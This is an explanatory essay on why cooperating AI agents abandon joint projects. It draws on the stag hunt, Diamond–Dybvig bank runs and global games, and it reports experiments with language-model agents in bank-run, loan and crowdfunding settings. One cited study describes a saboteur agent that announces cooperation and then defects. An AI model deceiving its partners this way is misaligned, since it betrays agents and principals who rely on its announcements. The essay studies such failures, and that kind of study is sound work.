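# Guarantees that keep cooperative AI agents from leaving when others attack or defect

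## Why cooperating agents leave, and what a guarantee would change

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as writing code, booking travel or bargaining with suppliers. When several agents work together, each can stop contributing and take what it can get alone. That decision is an exit, and what the agent then receives is its outside option. Some exits are harmless, but others damage a project that every participant wanted to continue, because the remaining agents carry more of the burden or can no longer finish the work. Those agents then have a reason to leave too. An exit spiral is a chain of such departures, and it can start simply because agents expect others to leave soon.

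A bank run is an exit spiral in which depositors withdraw because they expect others to, and many governments insure deposits to prevent it. Under a similar guarantee for AI agents, a third party or a common fund would promise to limit an agent's loss if cooperation fails, in the hope that the agent stays even when others attack the project or abandon it.

The problem is most severe when agents act for different people or organisations, known as their principals. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which proposes a protocol for coordinating such agents, lists several cases: legal agents of two counterparties drafting one contract, agents of competing teams sharing a compute cluster, and agents of rival organisations negotiating a supply-chain allocation. In these cases, no principal has authority over the others' agents, so none can order them to stay, and no agent can assume that the others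 share its goals.

### Fear and temptation

In the stag hunt, a game that takes its story from Rousseau, a player leaves out of fear that the other will. In Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001), a hunter who goes after hare gets 3, whatever the other hunter does. Two who hunt stag together get 4 each, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, meaning that neither hunter can gain by switching alone. The better choice depends on how likely a hunter thinks the other is to help with the stag. If that probability is *p*, hunting stag yields 4*p* on average, which is more than the hare's 3 only when *p* exceeds three quarters. A hunter who thinks help and desertion equally likely therefore goes for the hare, although both would do better hunting stag together.

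The prisoner's dilemma adds a temptation to defect. In Skyrms's version, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. A player gets one more by defecting whatever the other player does, so a selfish player has no reason to cooperate even with a partner they trust completely.

In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) measures the two motives as differences between payoffs. Fear is how much worse a player does by staying than by leaving when the partner leaves. Greed is how much better a player does by leaving than by staying when the partner stays. Both terms refer to these differences, not to feelings in a program. Skyrms's payoffs give the following values:

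| Game | Both stay | Stays, partner leaves | Leaves, partner stays | Both leave | Fear | Greed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, repeated | 7.5 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 1 | −0.5 |

A guarantee compensates a player who stays when the partner leaves, so it reduces only fear. In the stag hunt, raising the deserted player's payoff from 0 to 3 removes fear. Staying then yields as much as leaving if the partner leaves, and more if the partner stays. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, raising the deserted player's payoff from 1 to 2 also removes fear, but leaving a partner who stays still yields 4 instead of 3. The guarantor would be covering losses without giving a selfish player any reason to stay.

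The last row of the table shows why the stag hunt may still be the right model for many ventures that look like prisoner's dilemmas. Skyrms assumes a 0.6 probability that another round will follow each one, and compares a player who always defects with one who cooperates until the other defects. Over the whole relationship, greed becomes negative while fear stays positive. Applying this to AI agents assumes that the same agents meet again and that each can recognise the one that deserted it.

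The stag hunt gets harder as the group grows. Skyrms cites Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. The stag hunt has strategic complementarity, meaning that an action becomes more attractive as more others take it. Cooper and John (1988) showed in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* that this property can give an economy several equilibria, some better for everybody than others. According to *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024), if every player also benefits when others contribute more, the equilibrium with the most contribution is the best for all and the one with the least is the worst for all. No player therefore gains when cooperation in a stag hunt collapses, which is why *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) can list miscoordination as a risk separate from conflict.

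### Ten agents and a shared database

Suppose ten firms each assign an agent to build a common database of fraudulent invoices. An agent that leaves the project gets 0. An agent that stays gains 3 if at least eight of the ten stay. Otherwise it loses 6, because its firm has paid for the work and disclosed its records for nothing.

The project still succeeds if two agents leave, but fails if a third does. Eight stayers gain 3 each, or 24 in total, while seven lose 6 each, or 42 in total. Only two outcomes are stable, everyone staying and everyone leaving. In Baumann's terms, fear is 6, because an agent that leaves a failing project avoids a loss of 6, and greed is −3, because an agent that leaves a successful one forfeits 3.

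If the project succeeds with probability *s* when the agent stays, staying is worth 3*s* − 6(1 − *s*) on average, which is positive only when *s* exceeds two thirds. Success requires at least seven of the other nine agents to stay. If the nine decide independently and are equally reliable, each must stay with a probability of about 77 per cent for *s* to reach two thirds. At 70 per cent each, the project succeeds less than half the time and an agent that stays loses 1.8 on average.

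In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of language models play stag hunts that succeed only if a minimum number of agents stay. A simulator secretly reversed some agents' choices before the others saw them and before it counted the result. In groups of five that needed three stayers, with four agents' choices reversed, the original choices would have met the threshold in 78 per cent of rounds, but only 12 per cent succeeded. A guarantee can change what agents choose, but it does not replace contributions that are lost after agents choose to stay.

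A free rider, an agent that takes the benefits of cooperation without contributing, cannot arise in the ten-agent example as it stands. It can if we change one number, so that an agent that leaves keeps a copy of the database, worth 4, whenever eight others keep the project going. Each agent would then like to be one of the two that the project can spare, but if a third also leaves, everybody loses the database. Refunding the stayers' loss of 6 does not reduce this temptation.

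An adversary aims to make cooperation fail, even if that leaves it somewhat worse off too. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, made a similar distinction for computer networks without a central authority. Their "rational" members break the rules only when they gain a net benefit from it, while their "Byzantine" members may break them for any reason, including a malfunction or a preference for harming the system. Three adversaries are enough to make the database fail, however confident the other seven agents are.

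When a group needs every member to cooperate, a single defector can make it fail. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) describes a stag hunt among four language models. Each model received 10 if all four cooperated. A defector always received 3, and a cooperator received 0 if anyone else defected. One agent always announced "stag" and then defected, although full cooperation would have given it more. The group succeeded in 77 per cent of rounds without this saboteur and in none with it. The other agents cooperated 98 per cent of the time in the first round and 43 per cent in the second. Models that mostly gave up after the betrayal averaged 2.42 a round, while those that tended to keep trying averaged 0.45. A guarantee would have compensated the persistent models, perhaps for many rounds, but it would not have made joint success any more likely.

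### Guarantees, commitments and punishments

A guarantee can take three forms. A welfare floor guarantees an agent a minimum payoff. In the ten-agent example, a floor of 0 for agents that stay would offset the whole loss of 6. An insurance pool collects premiums or deposits from its members and compensates them for losses defined in advance. Liquidity support is a loan of money, computing time or other resources to a venture that is sound but cannot meet its immediate demands.

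All of them leave the agent free to go, whereas a commitment is an enforced promise to stay for a stated time. Avramopoulos (2012), in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, distinguishes the two in a study of why better internet protocols fail to spread. A network operator that adopts secure routing alone bears the cost and gets no protection, so each operator waits for the others. Avramopoulos analyses two remedies: an outside insurer that covers the cost of adopting early, and an election, which works only if somebody can enforce the participants' voluntary commitments.

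Punishments reduce what an agent gains by leaving, so they can deter agents from leaving out of greed, which a guarantee cannot do. This matters because recent language models do defect when tempted. In the benchmark *CoopEval* (2026), models play the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which private and common interests conflict. Tewolde reports the results in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The models averaged 0.072 with no supporting mechanism, 0.587 with repeated play, and 0.801 with contracts under which agents pay one another according to their actions.

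If contracts do so well, guarantees are needed only where contracts are unavailable or where something other than temptation prevents cooperation. Both situations occur. Punishing an agent for leaving requires power over that agent or its principal, and agents of independent principals often meet where nobody has such power. A guarantor instead needs resources and a way to verify the loss.

AI agents have also failed to cooperate when they had no temptation to defect. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) put four different language models into a stag hunt and saw no cooperation. When each model could first send the others a single word, cooperation rose to 96.7 per cent. The word changed what each agent had reason to expect, but not the payoffs. This result also weakens the case for guarantees, since a one-word message was enough without one. But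 messages are not binding, and the saboteur in El Mir and colleagues' study used such a channel to deceive. A guarantee is therefore worth providing mainly where agents cannot rely on what the others announce.

### Whose fear it is

A depositor who joins a bank run is worried about their own money, but an AI agent has no savings to lose. In the database example, the firm bears the loss of 6. The agent stays engaged only in the sense that it keeps contributing because its objective or its principal's instructions direct it to. A guarantee can influence that behaviour if the agent takes the changed payoffs into account itself, or if the principal does so and instructs the agent accordingly.

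*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt the direct route. It used a game in which six players each received 40 units and could pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, there was a known probability that a disaster would destroy everyone's savings. In the original version of the game, human groups reached the target in half of their games when that probability was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent. Four of the five commercial models tested paid in roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying could only lose them money. When three models were asked separately which strategy earned more, they mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they played almost the same way at every risk.

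The stake in this game is a disaster that follows failure, which is not quite the loss that a guarantee covers. Still, a guarantee works by changing stakes, and these models hardly reacted to the stakes but did react to their partners. For four of the models, the kind of partner they faced explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in what they paid, and the risk of disaster explained at most 5 per cent. One model, Qwen3-235B, typically paid its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth, equally often whether or not the group needed the money. Groups of five Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players and one Qwen3-235B reached the target in 11 of 30 games, whereas groups of only Gemini players always reached it. Qwen3-235B's exit followed the round number and had little to do with fear, so insurance against loss would probably not have prevented it.

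Instructions had more effect, at least when the risk was zero. When Huynh and colleagues added an opening saying that only the agent's own final cash mattered, average payments at zero risk fell from 18.0 units to 0.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 19.9 to 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, though Grok 4.20 barely changed. So it may be better to address a guarantee to whoever writes the instructions than to the model. Principals can also step in after the work has begun. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), which discusses agents that negotiate bills or telephone businesses for their users, describes users and agents exchanging briefings, clarifications and results throughout the task. A firm can call its agent back partway through. And if the agent has a standing instruction to withdraw at the first sign of trouble, a guarantee that satisfies the firm's lawyers won't change what the agent does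 until someone rewrites that instruction.

The proposal relies on an analogy with bank deposit insurance, and that analogy still has to be justified. An insurer can repay a lost deposit in full, but no payment can make a firm's records secret again after the firm has disclosed them to a shared database. The analogy also draws attention to withdrawals from banks that would have survived if depositors had waited. Some joint projects between AI agents have already failed, and an adversary controls others. Agents should leave those projects, and a guarantee that keeps them there increases the loss.

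## How the expectation of exit causes exit

A bank whose investments are entirely safe can still fail because its depositors expect it to. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) shows this with a model that is the starting point for most later theory of runs. Nobody in the model is hostile or misinformed about the bank's investments, and most depositors would be better off if everyone who could wait to withdraw did so.

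### A sound bank that fails

The model has three dates. Money invested at date 0 grows if it is left until date 2, but anyone who ends the investment at date 1 gets back only what they put in. Economists call such an asset illiquid because selling it early brings in less than its later payoff is worth. At date 1 each saver learns whether they need their money at once or can wait. Nobody else can observe this, so savers cannot buy ordinary insurance against needing money early.

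A bank can provide that insurance indirectly. It pools the savings, promises a fixed sum to anyone who asks at date 1, and divides whatever remains at date 2 among those who waited. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical version for teaching, in which 100 savers deposit 1 each. A quarter of them will need their money early, but at date 0 nobody knows which ones. Each unit the bank invests is worth 1 at date 1 or 2 at date 2.

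The bank promises 1.28 at date 1. If only the 25 savers who need cash withdraw, it liquidates 32 of its 100 units. The other 68 double to 136, so each of the 75 who waited receives 1.813. Savers who invested alone would get 1 if they withdrew early or 2 if they waited. The deposit pays slightly less on average (1.68 instead of 1.75), but the savers in Diamond's model dislike risk enough to prefer it.

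The promise of 1.28 also makes the bank fragile. At date 1 its assets are worth 100, but it owes 128 if everybody asks. Each early withdrawal takes out more than one depositor's share and leaves less for the rest:

| Depositors who withdraw at date 1 | Units the bank liquidates | Payment at date 2 to each who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.0 | 1.81 |
| 40 | 51.2 | 1.63 |
| 56 | 71.7 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 73.0 | 1.26 |
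| 70 | 89.6 | 0.69 |
| 79 or more | 100 (all) | 0 |

A depositor who can wait compares the last column with 1.28. Waiting pays more if at most 56 people withdraw; otherwise, withdrawing pays more. The bank serves depositors in order of arrival and cannot pay someone less because many others are queuing behind them. It can pay 78 people in full. Paying a 79th would bring the total to 101.12, which is more than the bank has, so the remaining 22 get practically nothing.

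Both outcomes are equilibria. If everyone expects only 25 withdrawals, the other 75 depositors do best to wait. If everyone expects a run, each depositor does best to join it, since a place in the queue offers a 78 per cent chance of 1.28 and waiting offers nothing. Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* makes the same point about the financial crisis of 2007–08, that a panic can be rational for each member of a group but irrational for the group as a whole. In the run, depositors receive 1 on average but risk getting nothing, so all of them do worse than if they had never used the bank.

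The bank could rule out runs by promising only 1 at date 1. It could then always pay, but its depositors would be no better off than if they had invested alone. Diamond and Dybvig conclude that a deposit contract safe from runs provides no liquidity. Something similar may hold for joint projects between AI agents. A firm may agree to send its agent only because it can call the agent back at any time, and without that right, the project might never start.

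A run starts only when expectations shift a lot. In Diamond's example, a depositor who forecasts 27 withdrawals instead of 25 still waits. For a large enough shift, nearly all depositors must see the same thing and believe that the others have seen it. A newspaper story that the bank is in trouble could start a run even if many readers know it is false, because they may expect other readers to act on it. Diamond also sees a reason for banks to have large lobbies, since passers-by may mistake a queue in the street for a run.

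### One threshold instead of two outcomes

The model shows that a run is possible but not how likely it is, which a guarantor would need to know. *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (Goldstein and Pauzner, 2005) works out that likelihood with a model in which depositors have slightly different information. It adapts global games, a technique Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993.

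*Global Games* (Morris and Shin 2000) explains the technique with an example from Carlsson and van Damme. Two players each decide whether to invest in a project of quality θ. A player who stays out gets 0. A player who invests gets θ if the other invests too, and θ − 1 if the other stays out. Suppose both players know θ exactly. If θ is above 1, each does better to invest whatever the other does, and if θ is below 0, each does better to stay out. If θ is between 0 and 1, the players are in a stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which both invest and another in which neither does.

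Now suppose each player sees θ with a small private error. A player whose estimate is below 0 stays out. A player whose estimate is just above 0 thinks it about as likely as not that the other's estimate is lower, so the other may well stay out. Investing then has an expected payoff of about minus one half, so this player stays out too. The same reasoning applies to a player with a slightly higher estimate, and so on upwards. It also works downwards from 1, because a player whose estimate is just below 1 thinks it about as likely as not that the other's estimate is higher and that the other will invest. The two lines of reasoning meet at one half, so each player invests if their estimate is above one half and stays out if it is below, however small the errors are.

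The single outcome need not be good. If θ is 0.3 and both players see it almost exactly, both stay out, although investing together would have given each 0.3.

With many players, the threshold depends on what a player whose estimate is exactly at the threshold believes about how many others will invest. Those with higher estimates invest, but the player can't tell from its own estimate how it ranks among the others, so it regards every possible number of investors as equally likely. The threshold is the estimate at which a player with this uniform belief is indifferent between investing and not investing. Morris and Shin derive a simple rule from this, in which a player estimates the state of the project, treats every share of cooperating partners as equally likely, and chooses the better action. Away from the threshold the uniform belief is wrong, but the rule still picks the equilibrium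 action. A program could follow it without reasoning about what other players believe about each other's beliefs.

The standard proof assumes that leaving becomes more attractive with every further departure, which is not quite true of banks. The incentive to run on a bank is strongest when withdrawals are just enough to exhaust its assets. After that, more people in the queue only reduce each one's chance of being paid. Goldstein and Pauzner proved that a single threshold still exists if depositors' errors are uniformly distributed. They also found that the threshold rises with the payment the bank promises to early leavers, so more generous terms lead to runs in conditions the bank would otherwise have survived. If AI agents' projects behave the same way, better terms for leaving would make exit spirals more frequent.

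### A fund with thirty possible leavers

*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to a mutual fund, which invests its members' money and buys back their shares on request. The paper uses the model as a benchmark for how AI investors behave, and the numbers are small enough to work through by hand.

Fifty investors hold one share each. Thirty of them are active and must decide whether to leave now, and the other twenty always stay. An investor who leaves receives 1. To raise that sum quickly the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, so its illiquidity is 0.25. If *W* investors leave, each one who stays later receives

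(50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*) × 2θ,

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing. The fraction in front is the part of a stayer's claim that survives the departures. It equals 1 if nobody leaves and about 0.65 if 29 do.

If nobody else leaves, staying is worth 2θ. When θ is below 0.50 this is less than 1, so an investor should leave even if all the others stay. If all 29 other active investors leave, staying is worth about 1.31θ, which exceeds 1 only when θ is above about 0.76 (Anand and colleagues give 0.77). Above that point an investor should stay even if all the others leave. When θ is between 0.50 and about 0.76 and everybody knows its value, both "all leave" and "all stay" are equilibria.

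With private estimates, the investor at the threshold regards every number of departures from 0 to 29 as equally likely. The surviving fraction then averages 0.874, so staying is worth about 1.75θ, which exceeds 1 when θ is above 0.572. The following values show how the three calculations compare with the 1 that an investor gets by leaving:

| θ | Staying, if nobody else leaves | Staying, if 29 others leave | Staying, under a uniform belief | Result |
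|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.79 | All 30 leave, and should |
| 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.72 | 0.96 | All 30 leave, although staying together pays more |
| 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.85 | 1.14 | All stay |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.05 | 1.40 | All stay |

When θ is between 0.50 and 0.57, the fund's investments are worth keeping, and the active investors leave only because each fears that the others will. At a θ of 0.55, every investor would receive 1.10 if no one left. Instead, the thirty active investors take 1 each, and the forced sales reduce the payment to each of the twenty passive investors to 0.69. Together, the passive investors lose more than twice as much as the active ones. A project between AI agents could also have passive members, such as firms that joined under a fixed contract or that check on their agents only once a week.

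The width of this panic zone depends on how much a quick sale costs. The threshold is 0.51 at an illiquidity of 0.05 and 0.61 at an illiquidity of 0.35. If selling costs nothing, the zone disappears because departures no longer harm anyone. Unlike Diamond and Dybvig's bank, the fund can always pay everyone who asks to leave, since thirty departures use only 37.5 of its 50 units. A run can therefore happen without a queue, as long as those who leave pass the cost of their departure on to those who stay.

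### The database project under a uniform belief

Each of the ten agents who build the invoice database gains 3 by staying if the project succeeds and loses 6 if it fails, while leaving is worth 0. An agent should therefore stay only if it thinks success is at least two thirds likely. Under a uniform belief, the number of other agents who stay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The project needs eight agents, so if this agent stays, it succeeds when 7, 8 or 9 others do, which has a probability of three tenths. Staying is then worth 3 × 0.3 − 6 × 0.7, or −3.3. Every agent can make the same calculation, so all ten leave and give up a joint gain of 30.

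With a loss of 6 on failure, an agent with this belief would stay only if the gain from success were at least 14 instead of 3. With the original payoffs, the agents would stay if the project could succeed with any four of the ten. The theory predicts collapse in projects that need almost everyone.

This result needs assumptions that the original example did not include. The agents must be unsure about something, such as what the finished database will be worth, and form private estimates of it. If every agent knows the payoffs exactly, both outcomes remain equilibria and the theory does not choose between them. The standard argument also requires some conceivable case, however unlikely, in which an agent would stay even if all the others left. For example, one firm's records might turn out to be sufficient on their own. Without such a case, Goldstein and Pauzner note, there are again several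 equilibria, although common criteria for choosing among them still select the same one.

Agents may also know more about one another than a uniform belief allows. An agent whose nine partners have all completed twenty earlier projects has little reason to think they are as likely to all leave as to all stay. The agents can talk as well. Morris and Shin discuss a version of the two-player game in which the players first tell each other what they have observed. Reporting honestly and then investing efficiently can be an equilibrium if a player who stays out gains nothing from the other's investment. That condition holds in the original database project, where an agent that leaves gets 0 whatever the others do. It fails in the variant where a leaver keeps a useful copy of the database, so an agent that plans to leave would want to persuade the rest to stay.

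Morris and Shin show that a single threshold survives only if private information is precise enough relative to public information. In their investment game with many players, if public news leaves uncertainty about θ with a standard deviation of 1, private errors can have a standard deviation of up to about 2.7 before several equilibria can return. If public news is more precise and leaves a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit for private errors falls to about 0.034.

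AI agents may often be in the second situation. Agents that read the same logs and project dashboard, and perhaps run on the same underlying model, will form nearly the same estimates. For them, the original model with two equilibria may describe the danger better than the threshold does. A failed status check that all of them see could then trigger exits, as the newspaper story does in Diamond's example, even if each agent can tell that the fault is trivial.

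### Runs as a response to bad news

An older view holds that depositors run because the bank really is in trouble. Diamond and Dybvig trace it to Irving Fisher, who in 1911 described runs as attempts to cut losses once a bank's assets no longer cover its deposits. Goldstein and Pauzner review later models of this kind, including one by Allen and Gale from 1998, in which everyone who runs would have done so even if nobody else had. In these models, depositors leave together because they respond to the same bad news, not because they expect others to leave.

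Chari and Jagannathan proposed a theory in 1988 that lies somewhere between the two. In their theory, some depositors know how the bank is doing, and the others try to infer it from withdrawals. The uninformed depositors may run on a healthy bank if they misread withdrawals made for unrelated reasons. AI agents could easily make the same mistake. If a firm recalls its agent from the database project to save money, the other nine agents may conclude that the recalled agent found corrupted records.

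Goldstein and Pauzner's theory combines bad news with panic. Runs happen only when conditions are below a threshold, so they follow bad news, but just below that threshold depositors would have waited if they had trusted one another to wait. This theory is hard to distinguish from one based on bad news alone by looking at which banks failed, because both predict that runs strike weak banks. The theories differ on what a depositor would have done if the others had stayed, which nobody observes directly.

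For the fund in *Ex Machina*, Anand and colleagues assume that every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If investors see θ almost exactly, all thirty leave about 57 per cent of the time. In roughly seven out of eight of these cases, θ is below 0.50 and leaving is the right decision; the rest are panics. This proportion follows from the chosen numbers and is not an estimate for real funds or AI agents, but it shows that even in a model designed to produce panics, bad investments can cause most mass departures.

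These theories imply very different payouts for a guarantor. If a run would be pure panic, the guarantor can prevent it without paying anything, as long as everyone believes the promise. Deposit insurance works this way in Diamond and Dybvig's model. If the project is bad, the guarantor has to pay.

### When agents' projects resemble banks

Diamond and Dybvig point out that runs can happen to companies other than banks. A company that finances slow projects with very short loans is exposed, because a lender who expects the others to demand repayment will do the same. This reasoning applies to AI agents' work outside finance only if each exit hurts those who remain, agents can leave quickly, and those who leave early do better than those who leave late.

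The first condition does not always hold. When several teams' agents compete for time on one computing cluster, a team that withdraws frees machines for the others. This makes staying more attractive, so the exit cannot start a spiral. The database project can spare two agents, so a single departure does not threaten the remaining agents unless they expect at least two more.

Speed matters because when depositors can withdraw quickly, each has to decide before knowing what the others will do. If each firm had to give a month's notice before recalling its agent from the database project, the others could see how many notices had arrived and look for replacements, so they would have less reason to leave just because they expected others to. A program can stop contributing within a second, faster than any depositor can withdraw, but an agent that needs approval from its firm's lawyers may be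 slower than most depositors.

In a bank run, the first depositors to arrive get their deposits in full, while those who wait may get nothing. Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* calls this a first-mover advantage. In the database project, the advantage depends on when the firms bear their costs. If each firm pays and discloses records in stages, an agent that leaves before the collapse saves its firm part of the loss of 6. An agent has no reason to hurry if every firm hands over everything on the first day, because leaving on the second day saves nothing.

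A shared pool of prepaid computing credits would meet all three conditions. Suppose several firms pay into the pool, most of the credits are committed to a long training job, and any firm's agent can reclaim its full contribution at any moment. Stopping the job early wastes the credits already spent, and the last agents to ask find the pool empty. A group of agents writing software together is usually much less like a bank. An agent that leaves may badly delay the others, but it takes nothing from a common fund and gains nothing by leaving first.

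## What AI agents do in run-like experiments

Most language models that researchers have put in charge of simulated deposits withdraw from a bank that would have survived if they had stayed. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested seven models in September 2026, without instructing any of the agents to cause trouble, and 77 per cent of the banks failed. In a second setting, where lenders could refuse to renew a loan, 83 per cent of the borrowers defaulted. In a third, where backers pledged money to a project, only 23 per cent of the projects failed to launch.

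### Three ventures that could have succeeded

In the bank setting, fifteen copies of one model each hold deposits of about one unit for up to twelve rounds. Depositors get 1 per unit if they withdraw, or 1.114 if they stay to the end and the bank survives. The bank has 1.125 units of cash, and once that runs out it must sell assets for 0.85 that would be worth 1.131 if it held them. It becomes insolvent once withdrawals exceed 8.48 units. If it fails just past that point, those who stayed receive about 0.84 per unit. Compared with leaving at once, staying to the end therefore gains 0.114 or loses about 0.16 per unit, so it has the higher expected payoff only if the bank is at least 59 per cent likely to survive.

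The loan setting has eight creditors and one borrower, whose assets mature later than its debts. Loans come due in pairs in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a creditor whose loan is due either demands repayment or extends it for a round. The borrower has almost no cash and gets 0.70 for each unit of assets it sells early, so it becomes insolvent as soon as both creditors in the first pair demand repayment. Of the 29 defaults, 26 happened before the first asset matured in round 4.

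In the crowdfunding experiment, a project needs 14 of 15 backers to pledge within nine rounds. Most projects launched, although theory would predict that a one-shot project needing almost everyone would fail. If a project does not launch, backers get their pledges back and lose only the 3 per cent interest per round they could have earned elsewhere.

The refund may not explain the results, because the settings differ in other ways. A backer who hesitates takes nothing from the pool and can pledge a round later, whereas each withdrawal from the bank can force a sale at a loss. Fu and colleagues also prompted the models differently, asking them to simulate the behaviour of a depositor or a creditor but telling them only that they were backers in the crowdfunding setting. A model that simulates a depositor may reproduce what human depositors do, which is a different task from looking after a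 principal's money.

### What the failure rates measure

Fu and colleagues deliberately chose numbers that put each venture near its tipping point, where it succeeds if the agents coordinate and can easily fail if they do not, so the 77 per cent is not a forecast. They reran the bank with more cash and better assets, using four of the seven models. Three of 20 banks survived, up from one of 20 with the same models and the original numbers. The bank runs therefore do not depend on one finely tuned balance sheet, although the rerun left out the only model with which the bank had never failed.

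DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept the bank alive in all five of its episodes. MiniMax-M3 did so twice and Qwen3.8-Flash once, while Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3-Flash and two versions of GPT-5.6 never did. But DeepSeek's borrower defaulted all five times, while Claude's survived three times, so a model that is steady in one setting may run in another. Five episodes are also too few to measure any single model's success rate precisely, since the true rate for a model that scored zero out of five could be as high as 43 per cent. Every agent in an episode was a copy of the same model, so the results do not show how mixed groups behave.

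The way the simulator turned answers into actions probably added some exits. Each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulator drew the action at random. Withdrawal was final, so small probabilities accumulated over the rounds. A depositor that reports 7 per cent in every round has a 58 per cent chance of leaving within twelve rounds. If all fifteen do this, expected withdrawals come to 8.7 units, enough to make the bank fail. A model with the same assessment might stay every time if it had to pick one action. The depositors could not allow for the accumulation because they did not know how many rounds there were.

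Hedging cannot be the whole explanation, because the average reported probability rose towards 53 per cent over the episodes, far more than a cautious agent would report as a hedge. Fu and colleagues suggest a version with direct choices as a check for later work, which would be useful.

### Commitments that stopped runs

Fu and colleagues then let the agents make commitments, which the simulator enforced. They tried three arrangements:

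- With paid commitments, the bank, borrower or project founder offers agents a bonus for promising to stay, and an agent that accepts cannot leave until the promise expires.
- With central agreements, the same party asks for promises without paying for them, and an agent that signs can leave after giving one round's notice.
- With coalitions, the depositors, creditors or backers organise themselves. Members can see how much the others have committed and can vote to announce the total to outsiders. A member who wants to leave must give notice and cannot rejoin.

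The share of ventures that failed fell under every arrangement:

| Arrangement | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 83% | 23% |
| Paid commitments | 46% | 49% | 3% |
| Central agreements | 29% | 37% | 14% |
| Coalitions | 26% | 43% | 14% |

None of these is a guarantee, and paid commitments are close to the opposite of one, because the bank owes the bonus only if the venture succeeds. If the bank fails, a depositor who stayed gets no bonus and bears the whole loss. The bonus makes staying more attractive if the others stay too, but doesn't help an agent if the others leave. It also makes failure slightly more likely, because the simulator counts promised bonuses as debts when it checks a bank's solvency. Banks used bonuses sparingly. On average, depositors committed 8.9 units under paid commitments, 10.2 under central agreements and 11.9 in coalitions.

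Episodes succeeded more often when agents committed funds early. When agents had committed more than 45 per cent of the funds within three rounds, 82 per cent of episodes succeeded, compared with 37 per cent when they had committed 10 per cent or less. This comparison somewhat overstates the link, because the low group includes every episode in which agents had no means of committing. Without those episodes, the success rate in bank runs still rises from 58 per cent in the lowest band of early commitment to 91 per cent in the highest. But the agents chose whether to commit, so part of the difference may arise because models inclined to commit are also more inclined to stay.

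Fu and colleagues attribute the pattern to confidence: agents see that others have committed and so feel less need to leave. The bank result also has a simpler explanation. The bank fails only after 8.48 of its 15 units have left, so it is safe once depositors have locked in a little over 6.5 units, or about 43 per cent. Everyone else can then withdraw without causing it to fail, as long as the locks hold and the bank has promised no bonuses. On average, coalition members locked in 6.35 units in the first round alone. Much of the protection may therefore have come from removing the ability to leave, which a guarantee does not do.

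There is also some evidence that commitments raise the confidence of agents who haven't made them. In bank runs with coalitions, depositors outside the coalition reported a withdrawal probability of around 20 per cent, well below the level without any arrangement. One copy of Claude Sonnet 5 that had not signed a central agreement put its own probability at 5 per cent because, it said, others had committed 5.604 units and nobody had withdrawn. A guarantee would have to work only by changing what agents expect of one another. The experiment cannot show how strong this effect is, because the arrangements also gave agents fresher information. Announcements of commitments could arrive in the same round, while ordinary financial news came a round late.

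Coalitions hardly helped some models. Even with coalitions available, the GPT-5.6 Terra bank failed in all five episodes and the GPT-5.6 Sol bank failed in four. Commitment was voluntary, and Fu and colleagues attribute such differences between models to how much each one used them.

### Agents that learn from losses

Anand and colleagues, whose study is also a European Central Bank working paper, compared two kinds of AI investor in the mutual fund described earlier, where thirty of fifty investors can leave for a payment of 1. The first was a language model, and according to the March 2026 version of the study, they used only one, DeepSeek's R1-0528. The second was a Q-learning program, which starts with no knowledge of the game and learns from what it earns.

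A Q-learning program keeps one running score for leaving and one for staying. After each round, it replaces the score of the action it took with nine tenths of the old score plus one tenth of the new payoff. It chooses at random at first, then experiments less and less over 500,000 rounds. When the fund's return was certain and everyone knew the state of its investments, these programs behaved almost as theory predicts. All thirty left when θ, the measure of how well the fund is doing, was below about 0.56, and all stayed when it was higher.

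The programs behaved differently when the fund could default. In this version, if nobody leaves, a stayer gets 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff is the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should act the same way. But the programs left in nearly every case up to a θ of about 0.85, although staying pays more when θ is above 0.77, even if all the others leave.

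This happens because of how the program updates its scores. At a θ of 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average, but each default cuts the program's score for staying by a tenth. Five defaults in a row reduce a score of 1.6 to 0.94, which is less than the 1 from leaving. The chance of such a streak is only about one in 3,000, but over hundreds of thousands of rounds one is almost certain to happen. The program then usually leaves, and because it rarely tries staying again, it has little chance to correct the low score. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which once sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

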